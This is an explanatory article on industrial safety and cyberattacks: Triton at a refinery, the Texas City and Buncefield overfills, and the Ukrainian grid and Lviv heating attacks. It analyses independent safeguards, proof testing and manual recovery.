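Mandiant's parent company, FireEye, published the first incident report on 14 December 2017. Schneider's first statement described an isolated incident that was "not due to a vulnerability in the Triconex system" (The Washington Times, 2017). Five weeks later the company corrected itself. Security Boulevard's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day Flaw in Schneider Electric Safety Controllers* (2018) reports that Schneider's investigators had found an unknown flaw in the firmware, the controller's built-in software, of a small number of older versions. With the key at PROGRAM, the intruders could load a program, and the flaw let that program alter the firmware. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, gives a severity rating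 of 7.9 out of 10, which assumes an attacker who already has local access and high privileges. At the refinery, the network connection and the key had given the intruders much of that access.

Schneider fixed the flaw in a version of the controller it released in June 2018. Nearly four years later, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that plants were still using vulnerable controllers.

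### Sanctions and an indictment

On 23 October 2020 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2020), blacklisted the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM) in Moscow for undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. SC Magazine reports that the Treasury also sanctioned the institute's director, its deputy director and a programmer, Evgeny Gladkikh.

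A US grand jury indicted Gladkikh in June 2021, and prosecutors unsealed the case on 24 March 2022. According to the Justice Department's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, he faces one count of conspiracy to damage an energy facility and one of attempting to damage one, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and one count of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, with a maximum of five years. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

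Prosecutors also allege that the group went back into the refinery's network after the August shutdown and broke into a file server to learn how the company had responded. They allege that in 2018 the group studied similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers. In April 2019, Miller, Brubaker and colleagues confirmed in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the same attackers had broken into a second critical infrastructure facility, which they did not name.

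### Why the plant shut down safely

Investigators give two explanations for the shutdown. According to the passage of the FireEye report that CircleID (2017) reproduced, some controllers entered a failed safe state. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* adds FireEye's explanation that the application code in the redundant processors failed a validation check, which suggests that the design worked. The FBI attributes the anomaly that the controllers detected to bugs in Triton, which suggests that the shutdown was luck.

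The explanations are compatible because one describes the check and the other describes what it caught. Designers put such comparisons into safety controllers to find failing memory and faulty processors, and they work when one processor differs from the others. They would have missed malicious code that ran identically on all three processors, just as they would miss a wrong trip limit copied to all three. Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers later confirmed Triton's capability in test environments, so the design alone would probably not have stopped a more careful version.

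The design did determine what happened after the attackers made their mistake. On a controller without these checks, a botched installation might have damaged the trip logic while the plant kept running, and nobody would have known until the plant needed to trip. The attackers seem to have wanted to avoid a shutdown, since MITRE notes that their tool tried to return a controller to normal running if the installation failed. FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that they had stopped the plant by accident while still developing the ability to damage it.

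So the refinery's trips may well have been intact in August, but the attackers had nearly gained permanent remote control over them. With that control, they could have raised a limit or blocked a trip while the plant looked normal to its operators. Damage would still have required a demand, the safety engineers' term for an event that makes a trip necessary. The attackers could have waited for an ordinary breakdown or caused one themselves, since they already had access to a workstation in the control system.

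### Separate cabinets on a shared network

The refinery's safety system had its own controllers, separate from those that ran the process. It still failed the independence test that rules out shared software, configuration tools and networks, because one engineering workstation gave access to both sets of controllers. Jeffries and colleagues blame the owner for not properly isolating the safety network, and MITRE mentions poorly configured firewalls.

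The effect on risk is easy to calculate. Assume that the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, that the safety system fails to respond one time in 100, and that the relief valve also fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the vessel bursts with a frequency of

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year.

An intruder who disables the safety system raises this to 1/1,000 per year. An intruder who can also raise the pressure through the control system no longer has to wait ten years, and each attempt has one chance in 100 of bursting the vessel. Without a relief valve, each attempt succeeds. These figures are illustrative, but Jeffries and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation, called a layers of protection analysis, after Triton. Multiplying the figures is valid only if no single cause can remove two layers.

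Most of the official advice aims to make the safety network unreachable. The FBI recommends that safety workstations never connect to any other network, and that data leave the safety system only through a unidirectional gateway, a device that lets data out but nothing in. In a December 2017 alert, now on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's website, the Canadian government advised owners to remove the key and lock it away. Schneider's *Legacy Triconex Product Vulnerabilities* (2020) also recommends an alarm on the operator stations whenever a key is set to PROGRAM.

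That alarm appears on the operator display, which an intruder in the control system may be able to falsify. A lamp wired to a spare contact on the key switch, if the switch has one, would not depend on the display, and neither would a supervisor's weekly check of the keys. The key also gives less protection than a door lock, because the controller's software reads the key's position and uses it to accept or refuse the program. An intruder who has already changed that software may no longer need the key.

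### What would have protected the plant if the attack had worked

*TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, notes that mechanical safety devices limit the damage an attacker can do through a safety controller. Jeffries and colleagues list relief valves, dikes and distance as examples, and describe relay-based logic as less exposed to cyberattack. They do not say which of these the refinery had. The table shows what such protections can do and their limits.

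| Protection without software | What it does | Hazards it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | A spring gives way at a set pressure and lets fluid out | Leaks, overheating, fires, or a pressure rise faster than the valve can vent |
| Rupture disc | A thin metal sheet bursts at a set pressure, faster than a valve opens | The same, except some fast pressure rises, and it cannot close again |
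| Hardwired trip | A switch and relay cut fuel or power | Anything its own switch does not measure |
| Dike around a tank | Holds spilled liquid | Gas clouds, and the spill itself |
| Distance | Keeps people and other equipment away | Harm to staff working at the unit |

The controller that the intruders attacked in June handled two jobs that relief valves do little to help with. One was burner management, which keeps furnaces from exploding. If a flame goes out and fuel continues to flow, gas collects in the hot chamber and can ignite all at once. The pressure in the fuel pipe stays normal, so a relief valve on the pipe never opens. The furnace needs a flame detector that closes the fuel valve within seconds, and at the refinery the safety controller handled that shutoff.

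Sulfur recovery turns hydrogen sulfide, a toxic by-product of refining, into solid or liquid sulfur. The gas can kill within minutes at about 0.1 per cent in air. A valve in the wrong position can release it at ordinary pressure, again without opening a relief valve. Sulfur can also solidify in a cold pipe and block the path to the relief valve. Even a working relief valve releases gas into the air unless its outlet leads to a flare or a treatment unit.

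Staff with an emergency stop button may be the last protection. Jeffries and colleagues recommend manual observation and manual shutdown when the safety system is not fully working. But in many plants the button only sends a signal to the safety controller, which then cuts the power. An intruder who controls the controller's logic can make it ignore that signal. A button that breaks the valve's circuit directly works without the controller. An electrician can tell from the wiring drawings which kind a plant has.

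### The case for programmable safety logic

Refineries had a good reason to replace relays with computers. Relays can fail without anyone noticing, which matters greatly in a device that may wait years to act. A relay whose contacts have welded together looks exactly like a working one until somebody tests it or the plant needs it.

Engineers estimate the resulting risk with a short formula. If a device develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ per year, and staff carry out a proof test every T years, a fault that appears between two tests lasts T/2 on average. The chance of finding the device dead when the plant needs it is therefore about

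λ × T / 2.

A relay circuit that has one such fault in 50 years (λ = 0.02) and is tested yearly has a chance of failure of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, or one in 100. A programmable controller tests its own memory, processors and output circuits many times a day. If it has the same fault rate but finds 90 per cent of the faults itself, and staff repair those promptly, λ falls to 0.002 and the chance of failure to one in 1,000. The whole trip improves by less than the logic does, because sensors and valves usually fail more often than the logic between them.

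Avoiding false trips is another reason to use a programmable safety system. Each false trip interrupts production, and shutdowns and restarts are among the riskier periods in a plant's life. Staff who see too many may bypass the trip. Suppose a single channel trips falsely once in ten years. If there are three channels and two must agree, the plant trips falsely only if a second channel fails before technicians repair the first. For a false-trip rate s per channel and a repair time r, the frequency is about 6 × s² × r. With s = 0.1 per year and a three-day repair, this is about 0.0005 per year, or once in 2,000 years. Faults that affect several channels at once will make the real rate higher. Relays can also vote two out of three, but a refinery has hundreds of trips, and wiring them all this way is hard to do and harder to check.

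Programmable systems are also easier to test. A controller can move a shutdown valve a tenth of its travel while the plant runs, to check that the valve has not seized, and record the result. After a trip, the controller's log shows which signal crossed its limit first. Engineers can change a limit without rewiring a cabinet and risking a wrong connection.

All of these calculations assume that faults occur at random. An intruder who rewrites the program raises the chance of failure from one in 1,000 to a certainty for every trip in the controller at once. Voting among three processors doesn't protect against this common-cause failure, because all three run the intruder's program. At the refinery, the malware also spread to other controllers of the same type. To disable relay trips, someone has to work on each one in person with a tool.

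A proof test can expose an altered program if the tester applies a pressure above the limit to the sensor on the pipe and watches whether the valve closes, whatever the controller reports. With a yearly test, though, a tampered trip would stay in service for about six months on average.

A plant can also use both kinds of logic. Nuclear regulators require backups without software for some reactor functions. In a refinery, an engineer can put a relay contact in series with the safety controller's output, so that the current holding a fuel valve open passes through both. Either one can then close the valve, whatever the other does. The relay needs its own switch on the process, and ideally its own valve, because a single stuck valve would defeat both. Each added relay also causes false trips, so the arrangement makes sense only for the few hazards that no mechanical device covers, such as a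 furnace losing its flame. If an intruder took over the controller, the relay would still work 99 times in 100, provided somebody had tested it within the past year.

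## Texas City and Buncefield, 2005: backup level devices that had failed unnoticed

Independent protections can fail without an attack. In March 2005 a distillation tower overflowed at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, and in December a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. In both control rooms the level on the screen looked acceptable. Both vessels had a high-level switch that did not depend on the gauge behind the display, but neither switch worked.

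### Texas City: a falling reading on a filling tower

The 52-metre tower separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. On 23 March operators were restarting it after a month of maintenance. Its level transmitter measured only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. A software alarm sounded at 72 per cent of that span, and a hardwired switch should have sounded another at 78 per cent, when the liquid was 2.4 metres deep.

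The night shift began filling the tower at 2.15 a.m., according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The software alarm sounded at 3.09. The hardwired alarm did not sound, although the night operator kept filling the tower until the display read 99 per cent. By then the liquid was above the top of the transmitter's span.

The day shift resumed pumping at 9.51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. The written procedure required an open valve, but after a rushed exchange by phone and radio, the control board operator believed he should not send the heavy product to storage. For three hours, liquid flowed in and little or none flowed out, while the reading on the display fell.

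| Time | Display | Level implied by the display | Real level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the night's filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11.16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11.50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12.42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1.04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

At 1.14 p.m. the liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down the outside to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid in the pipe forced the valves open for six minutes. They protected the tower but discharged about 196,000 litres into a drum whose vent stack opened to the air instead of leading to a flare. The drum filled and flammable liquid shot out of the stack. At 1.20 an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around nearby trailers, none of whom were needed for the startup, and injured 180 people.

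### Why the tower's level devices failed

The transmitter measured level by weighing a displacer, a solid body that hung in the liquid. Buoyancy lifts the displacer in proportion to the liquid's density and the depth submerged, so the reading is correct only if a technician has set the transmitter for the right density. The data sheet that listed the density dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid, and the technicians said they did not have access to the data sheets.

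Once liquid covers the whole displacer, a further rise adds no buoyancy and the reading depends on density alone. Tests after the accident showed that the submerged transmitter read 100 per cent in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. At about 150°C, the temperature at the bottom of the tower when it overflowed, the density was about 0.55, which gives

0.55 / 0.705 = 78 per cent,

the figure on the screen. All morning the instrument had in effect been a thermometer. The furnace heated the liquid, the liquid became lighter and the reading went down. The operator believed it, because he expected the level to drop as a tower warmed up. Stuxnet's programmers had to record normal values to deceive the operators at Natanz, whereas here a wrong density setting produced a reading just as plausible.

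The hardwired switch was not connected to the transmitter. Plant records show that staff had reported several times in two years that the switch was not working. A technician replaced a part, but the fault remained, and further repairs stalled because the valves used to isolate the switch from the tower during maintenance were leaking. The maintenance software nevertheless listed the jobs as closed, one of them with no labour or materials charged. When investigators opened the switch, they found its moving parts worn, misaligned and binding.

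A sight glass, a window onto the liquid, should have let staff check the level by eye, but dirt on the inside had made it unreadable for years. Leaking valves had probably kept technicians from removing and cleaning it. Workers replaced the valves for the glass and the transmitter during the March shutdown, but nobody then cleaned the glass, and supervisors postponed the transmitter repair until after the startup. Leaking valves had thus delayed work on all three devices, a common-cause failure that separate wiring could not prevent.

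The failed switch did more harm than the dirty sight glass. Everyone knew the glass was useless, so nobody relied on it, but the board operator took the lack of an alarm from the switch as evidence that the level really had fallen. The switch was set to alarm at 78 per cent, and the display had been above that since the night shift, so a working switch would have been in alarm all morning even if the display had been right. Nobody in the control room could tell that the missing alarm meant a fault, because the switch's setting appeared in neither the startup procedure nor the training material.

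### Who could have known, and the flow balance

Several people knew about parts of the problem. Operators had reported faults in the level transmitter and the sight glass before the startup. On 22 March technicians began to check the critical alarms, but a supervisor stopped them because the unit was starting up, then initialled the procedure to show that the checks were complete. Managers had computer records of previous startups, and in 15 of the last 19, including the fatal one, the level had risen above the transmitter's range. Operators let it rise that high on purpose because too little liquid could damage the furnace. The software alarm had been on for more than 50 hours in those startups, so on 23 March the day shift learned nothing new from it.

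A 1993 hazard study of the unit listed these same level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, and a review of the relief system cited the transmitter and its alarm as reasons not to treat overfilling as a credible event. But no one added these devices to the refinery's list of critical instruments, which would have meant regular testing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of any work on the transmitter in the five years before the accident.

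The flow meters offered the best check. At 10.10 a.m. they showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was false, but even so the difference of 15,900 barrels a day is about 105 cubic metres an hour. Spread over the tower's cross-section of about 11.3 square metres, that raises the level by

105 / 11.3 = 9.3 metres an hour.

At that speed the liquid would climb the transmitter's whole span in ten minutes, yet the displayed level was falling. With the true outflow of zero, the level rises 11.7 metres an hour. Starting from 4 metres at 9.51, it would reach between 20 and 21 metres by 11.16, which agrees with the investigators' figure.

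Nobody calculated the balance between inflow and outflow. The two readings were on different screens, the control system did not compute the balance, and the procedure neither asked for it nor explained how to work it out. The operator was also running two other units and was probably tired after at least 29 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts. When he became concerned about the lack of outflow, he opened the valve, and the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The tower's contents swelled and overflowed within a quarter of an hour.

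Pressure and temperature were harder to interpret. The gas pressure in the tower rose to 2.3 bar at 12.41 because the liquid was compressing trapped nitrogen, but the crew blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier startups. The temperature rose faster than the procedure allowed, as it usually did. Comparing the pressure at the base with the pressure at the top would have shown the level much more clearly. Twenty metres of this liquid exert more than 1 bar at the base, while the 2.6 metres on the display would exert less than 0.2 bar. The tower had no instrument to measure this difference, and no automatic device to cut off the feed at a high level.

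### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a missing padlock

Buncefield stored fuel that arrived by pipeline and left mostly in road tankers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency, which jointly regulate such sites as the Competent Authority, investigated the accident. According to their report, *Buncefield*, petrol began flowing into the 6-million-litre Tank 912 at 6.50 p.m. on Saturday 10 December. At 3.05 the next morning the gauge stuck while the tank went on filling. The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, but all three alarms in the control room took their level from that gauge, so none of them sounded.

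At 5.37 a.m. petrol began to pour out of vents in the roof. A white cloud of vapour spread in the still air until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public saw it and alerted the staff. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 6.01, which started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and lasted five days.

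The tank's independent high-level switch should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded its own alarm. When the tank was new, in the early 1980s, its switch had no built-in means of testing. The model that Motherwell Control Systems fitted on 1 July 2004 had a test lever, which had to be padlocked in its working position between tests. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain this, and Motherwell apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. The depot's staff tested the switch periodically without knowing that they needed to lock the lever afterwards, so it either stayed in the position that disabled the switch or was free to drop into it.

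The static level was itself a warning, unlike the frozen rotor speed at Natanz, because a tank receiving petrol has to show a rising level unless tankers are drawing off as much. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the pipeline's flow before a late increase, about 1,400 cubic metres would have arrived between 3.05 and 5.37, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when a tank's level did not match its filling data, but the depot had not upgraded.

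The supervisors could not easily make the comparison themselves. They had no direct readings from this pipeline, which a control centre elsewhere operated, and the display for Tank 912 was hidden at or near the back of a stack of four other windows on the only screen. A poor shift handover had probably also confused them about which pipeline was filling which tank. Some of them believed the red emergency stop button on the screen would close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. To stop the flow, they would have had to phone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring company's site.

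The supervisors did, however, sometimes use a small alarm clock in the control room to remind them that a tank was nearly full. The clock was independent of the gauge, but they needed the correct flow rate to set it. The last 1,000 cubic metres of a tank take 1 hour 49 minutes to fill at 550 cubic metres an hour, but only 67 minutes at 900. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 without the supervisors' knowledge.

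The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top of its travel and letting it settle again. They logged only some of these faults, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. Motherwell's technicians came out repeatedly without finding the cause. One supervisor asked for a backup high-level switch because he no longer trusted the gauge. The request was sensible, but the new switch would not have helped if it had also lacked its padlock. Courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to the Health and Safety Executive's page *Buncefield response*.

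### The arithmetic of proof tests

The formula λT/2, used above for relays, applies to level switches too. Suppose a switch fails unnoticed once in 20 years, so that λ = 0.05 a year. This rate is illustrative and does not describe the switch at either site. With a thorough test every year (T = 1), the average chance of finding the switch dead is

0.05 × 1 / 2 = 0.025,

or one in 40.

If nobody tests the switch for ten years, the same formula gives 0.25, which is too high. It treats the failure rate as constant for the whole group of switches, but a switch that has already failed cannot fail again. The chance that a switch still works after a time t is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the period T gives the exact formula:

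average probability of failure = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

With λT = 0.5, this is 1 − 0.393/0.5, or about 0.21. By the end of the tenth year, the chance that the switch has failed is 39 per cent. The approximation is good enough for yearly tests, where the exact answer is 0.0246.

Both formulas assume that the test finds every fault. At Texas City, the tests missed a fault in a second alarm, on the drum that received the discharge from the relief valves. Technicians tested it every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a rod, which made the alarm sound. But the float had a corroded hole and was full of liquid, so it could not rise by itself. The manufacturer recommended testing the alarm by raising the liquid in the float's chamber, which would have exposed the hole. When the relief valves opened, the board operator noticed that this alarm was silent and went back to treating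 the problem as trapped gas. A working float could have given perhaps four or five minutes' warning before the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks the operators might then have sounded the emergency alarm, and some of the people nearby might have left.

The table shows what such mistakes do to the same illustrative switch.

| Testing practice | Average chance that the switch is dead |
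|---|---|
| Thorough test every year | 0.025 |
| No test for ten years | 0.21 |
| Test every six months that misses half of all faults, for ten years | 0.12 |
| Thorough yearly test, but one in ten leaves the switch disabled | 0.12 |

In the third row, frequent testing limits the risk from faults it can find to 0.006, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults it misses, which accumulate for ten years. The last row is a mild version of Buncefield. A switch disabled by a test stays disabled until the next test, so testing more often does not help if the testers repeat the mistake. Without the padlock, the chance of leaving the Buncefield switch disabled was probably far higher than one in ten.

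A known fault also adds to the chance of failure until staff repair it. Buncefield staff knew by early April 2004 that Tank 912's previous switch did not work, but used the tank without a working switch until July. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had no working switch for at least nine months. Those months alone make the average chance that the switch would fail when needed that year at least 0.75, or 30 times the figure for a switch tested yearly.

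How often the plant needs the switch matters as much. If the ordinary gauge and the operators let a tank overfill once in ten years, a switch with a failure chance of 0.025 reduces this to once in 400 years. If the gauge stuck every week, and only one sticking in 50 lasted long enough to overfill the tank, the switch would have to act about once a year and the tank would overflow about once in 40 years. The Competent Authority reports that Buncefield's unreliable gauge left the depot more dependent on the switch, which was often inoperable, and that this in turn increased its reliance on the gauge.

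### Gauges that people read

Reading a local gauge can also test it, which is an advantage over a switch. If an operator compares the gauge with the control-room display every eight hours, a disagreement goes unnoticed for one shift at most. With the same failure rate of 0.05 a year, λT/2 falls to about 0.00002. However, the operator has to compare them while the level is moving, because a needle stuck at its usual value will match the display when the level is steady. Startups and deliveries are good times to do this, and they are also when overfilling is most likely.

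At Texas City, a clean sight glass would have been enough to show that the level display was wrong. If it covered the same span as the transmitter, the operators outside should have seen the liquid's surface about four-fifths of the way up when the display read 80 per cent. A full glass shows no surface, so an inexperienced observer might mistake it for an empty one, but a full or empty glass would have contradicted the display.

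If nobody reads a gauge, it can stay broken for years, as the sight glass at Texas City did, while still being listed as a safeguard in the hazard study. A list of critical instruments would at least give every such gauge an owner, a date for its next test and a limit on how long the plant may run without it. Each test should cover everything from the liquid to the alarm or valve, and a second person should then check that the device is back in its working position.

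Henry Kister, an authority on distillation towers cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, advises plants not to go ahead with a startup without reliable level indication. On 13 December 2005, two days after the Buncefield explosion, BP was starting up a distillation tower at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana. The tower's new level transmitter had already failed, and two pressure indicators that could have revealed the rising liquid were not working either. The tower overfilled, liquid entered the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

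## Ukraine, 2015 and 2024: manual operation, false heating readings and a US law on analog backups

The Texas City operators could have stopped the tower from filling at any time if they had known its level. On 23 December 2015, dispatchers at three Ukrainian electricity companies had screens that correctly showed circuit breakers opening and towns losing power, but they could not stop it from their desks. Crews restored supply by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

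### The December 2015 blackout

The companies distribute electricity in the regions around Kyiv, Ivano-Frankivsk and Chernivtsi. Intruders had been inside their office networks for at least six months, having got in when employees opened infected email attachments. The intruders stole passwords and entered the control networks through remote connections that apparently required only a password, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training organisation.

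At about 3.30 p.m., operators at the Chernivtsi company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says staff filmed the cursor because their mice and keyboards had no effect. The intruders had also changed passwords to lock the operators out. At the Kyiv company, they sent commands from their own copy of the control software. Within about an hour, they had cut off customers of all three companies.

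*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an official US alert from February 2016, puts the number of customers who lost power at about 225,000. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, updated the alert in 2021 to blame Russian state hackers. A US team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not examine the technical evidence itself. Counts of affected substations vary more. Idaho National Laboratory gives at least 57, while E-ISAC and SANS give at least 27 and suspect that the true number is higher. It must be higher than 27, because their figures for the Kyiv company alone add up to 30.

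After causing the blackout by opening breakers, the attackers tried to prolong it. They overwrote the built-in software of serial-to-Ethernet converters, which pass the control centre's commands to substation equipment. This cut at least 16 substations off from remote control until technicians could replace the converters. A program called KillDisk left many office and control computers unable to start. The attackers had also scheduled some uninterruptible power supplies, battery units that keep computers running in a blackout, to switch off. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that one control centre lost its backup power at 6 p.m., so its staff could not see their network.

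An analyst who helped compile an early SANS report told Insurance Journal (2016) that the attackers "sort of blinded them in every way possible". But the attackers did not show the operators false readings, as Stuxnet had done at Natanz. Nobody in the control rooms had reason to think all was well, and the companies took their control systems offline and sent out engineers the same evening.

### What it took to restore power by hand

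The Kyiv company reconnected its 30 substations in three hours, and the last customers elsewhere had power again after about six. If a crew needed 45 minutes to reach and switch each substation, it could do four in three hours, so 30 substations would have taken eight crews. (The 45 minutes is an assumption.)

This was possible because a high-voltage breaker usually has controls on its own cabinet, and many close with a spring that a person can wind with a crank. A mechanical flag on the housing shows whether the contacts are open or closed. The flag is a local gauge that an intruder in the control centre cannot falsify.

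But the flag shows the state of only one breaker, and somebody has to decide which breaker to close first. Closing a breaker onto a line under repair can kill the workers, and reconnecting a whole town at once in December can overload a transformer because every heater starts together. Whoever decides needs reports from all the substations, and without their screens the companies depended on telephones to get them.

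| What the crews needed | What the attackers did to it |
|---|---|
| Breakers that a person can close on site | Opened them without damaging them |
| Local controls that work without the control network | Wiped the screens built into substation controllers in at least one case |
| Staff and vehicles | Nothing |
| Telephones between the office and the field | Shut off the exchange's backup power at one company |
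| Customers' reports of where the power was out | Flooded call centres with automated calls |

The second row matters most to substation designers. Some substations have a local control panel that is itself a Windows computer on the control network. If the control room's screens have failed, an engineer who drives to such a substation may find that its panel has failed too, whereas a panel of switches wired straight to the breaker still works.

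Analysts disagree about the purpose of the automated calls. Idaho National Laboratory says the flood kept the Kyiv company from learning where the power was out while it had no screens to consult. E-ISAC and SANS first thought the same, but later judged that the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers. Either way, the company lost a source of information that didn't depend on its control system. The telephone exchange at the Ivano-Frankivsk company was also separate from the control system, but an intruder on the network could switch off its battery supply through the supply's settings. Battery-powered radios would have avoided this.

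The three companies restored power in hours but took months to return to normal. The US alert of 25 February 2016 described all three as still running under "constrained operations". According to Idaho National Laboratory, they still could not operate the substation breakers remotely more than two months after the attack. Sobczak and Behr add that the companies did not trust their networks enough to go back.

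Running substations by hand for that long takes many people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. The 16 substations with ruined converters would need about 67 people, and all 57 would need about 240. The companies may have managed with fewer by sending crews only when something had to change, but then every ordinary fault would have had to wait for a crew to arrive.

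The attack could have done more harm in colder weather or if it had damaged equipment. December in Kyiv averages about −2°C, but temperatures rose above 10°C across much of the country on the day of the attack. The attackers also left the transformers and lines undamaged. If they had burned out the transformers, operating the breakers by hand would have been of little use. E-ISAC and SANS therefore advise utilities to review their restoration plans for attacks that do damage equipment. CISA recommends that contingency plans include the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", which is also the assumption behind an independent gauge.

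### Lviv, January 2024: cold water that the controllers reported as hot

Manual operation helps only when people know that something is wrong and what to do about it. The second Ukrainian case involved false measurements. Late in the evening of 22 January 2024, attackers disrupted a company in Lviv that supplied central heating to more than 600 apartment buildings. Repairs took almost two days in sub-zero weather. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, who work for the industrial security company Dragos, give the main account in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (2024), using details they received from Ukraine's security service.

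The attackers may have entered the company's network nine months earlier through a router exposed to the internet. The network did not adequately separate the router from the ENCO heating controllers. The attackers first replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the company used, so staff could no longer see the system's status. They then made the controllers report inaccurate measurements, and the heating failed.

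They did this using Modbus, a 1979 protocol that lets one device read or write numbers in another's registers, which are numbered slots in its memory. Standard Modbus has no passwords. Dragos had found a program, which it named FrostyGoop, that can read registers and write to one or several at once. It can therefore change any measurement or setting that the controller keeps in a writable register. Graham and colleagues infer that the attackers used FrostyGoop, partly because a file found with it contained the address of an ENCO controller. MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) describes the Modbus commands as legitimate, so the controllers were working as designed when they carried them out.

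Graham and colleagues do not say whether the false readings were too high or too low. SecurityWeek reports that the controllers showed the water as hot when it was not. That would explain the loss of heat, since a heating controller typically measures the temperature of the water going to the radiators and adjusts a valve on the hot supply to hold it at a target.

The published accounts don't establish how the attackers falsified the readings, and the effect would have depended on the method. If the target was 60°C, for example, and the attackers added 30 degrees to the true value, the controller would have closed the valve until its reading fell to 60. It would then have held the water at a true 30°C, leaving the radiators lukewarm. If the attackers overwrote the reading with a constant 65, the controller would have kept closing the valve because the water always seemed too hot, and the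 radiators would have gone cold. In both cases the false reading would have caused the harm directly, whereas Stuxnet's recorded pressures mainly hid what the valves were doing.

A dial thermometer on the pipe to the radiators would have shown the true temperature. A second one on the hot supply pipe would also have let a technician distinguish a false reading from a broken boiler. The temperatures below are illustrative.

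| Hot supply pipe | Pipe to the radiators | Controller's reading | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 60°C | 60°C | None, the system is working |
| 35°C | 35°C | 35°C | Fault at the boiler plant or in the network |
| 80°C | 35°C | 35°C | Stuck valve or failed pump in the building |
| 80°C | 35°C | 65°C | False reading |

In the last case the technician could open the valve or a bypass around it by hand, watching the thermometer to avoid sending scalding water into the building. It is unclear from the account by Graham and colleagues whether anyone in Lviv did this or how many controllers were affected. If each building had its own controller and each visit took an hour, 600 buildings would have needed 600 hours of work, or 30 hours each for 20 technicians.

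However, the thermometer would have been on a pipe in a basement, and the staff were elsewhere. The attack began late in the evening, so nobody was likely to walk past and read it. A thermostat wired to a bell or a telephone dialler would have given an earlier warning, but its limit would need to be set carefully, because heating companies send out cooler water in mild weather. A limit of 40°C might work in January but cause false alarms in April.

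Without such an alarm, the residents were the most reliable way to detect a loss of heat. Radiators cool within hours, but rooms in a large building take much longer. With a time constant of 60 hours, which is plausible for a heavy apartment block, a flat at 20°C with −5°C outside cools to about 17.6°C after six hours, 11.8°C after a day and 6°C after two days. Some residents asleep that night would probably have noticed nothing until morning, by which time a thermometer on the pipe would have been reading low for hours.

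Attackers have interfered with operators' displays since then, among them the Iranian-affiliated hackers in the US agencies' advisory of 2026.

### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

On 6 June 2016, less than six months after the Ukrainian blackout, four US senators led by Angus King of Maine introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. According to the Library of Congress summary reproduced by ProPublica, the bill would set up a two-year pilot programme in the Energy Department's national laboratories to find weaknesses and test technology that could isolate the most critical systems from cyberattack. Press coverage made the bill sound more sweeping. FCW (2016), a magazine about government technology, called it a "seemingly anachronistic" answer that would replace digital devices on the grid with analog ones, and Daily Energy Insider's *Senate prepares for hearing on energy infrastructure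 security legislation* described replacing computer-connected systems with human-operated ones.

The argument from Ukraine appears in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on a later version of the bill. The committee wrote that the 2015 attack could well have been worse, and that Ukraine relies on manual technology more than most American utilities do, but it gave no figures for either country. E-ISAC and SANS thought the three companies were attractive targets because their networks were automated enough for an intruder to open many breakers remotely. Both points can be true, since the companies had enough automation for the attack to work and enough hand-operated equipment and field staff to recover from it. A utility with the same automation but fewer crews would have taken longer to restore power.

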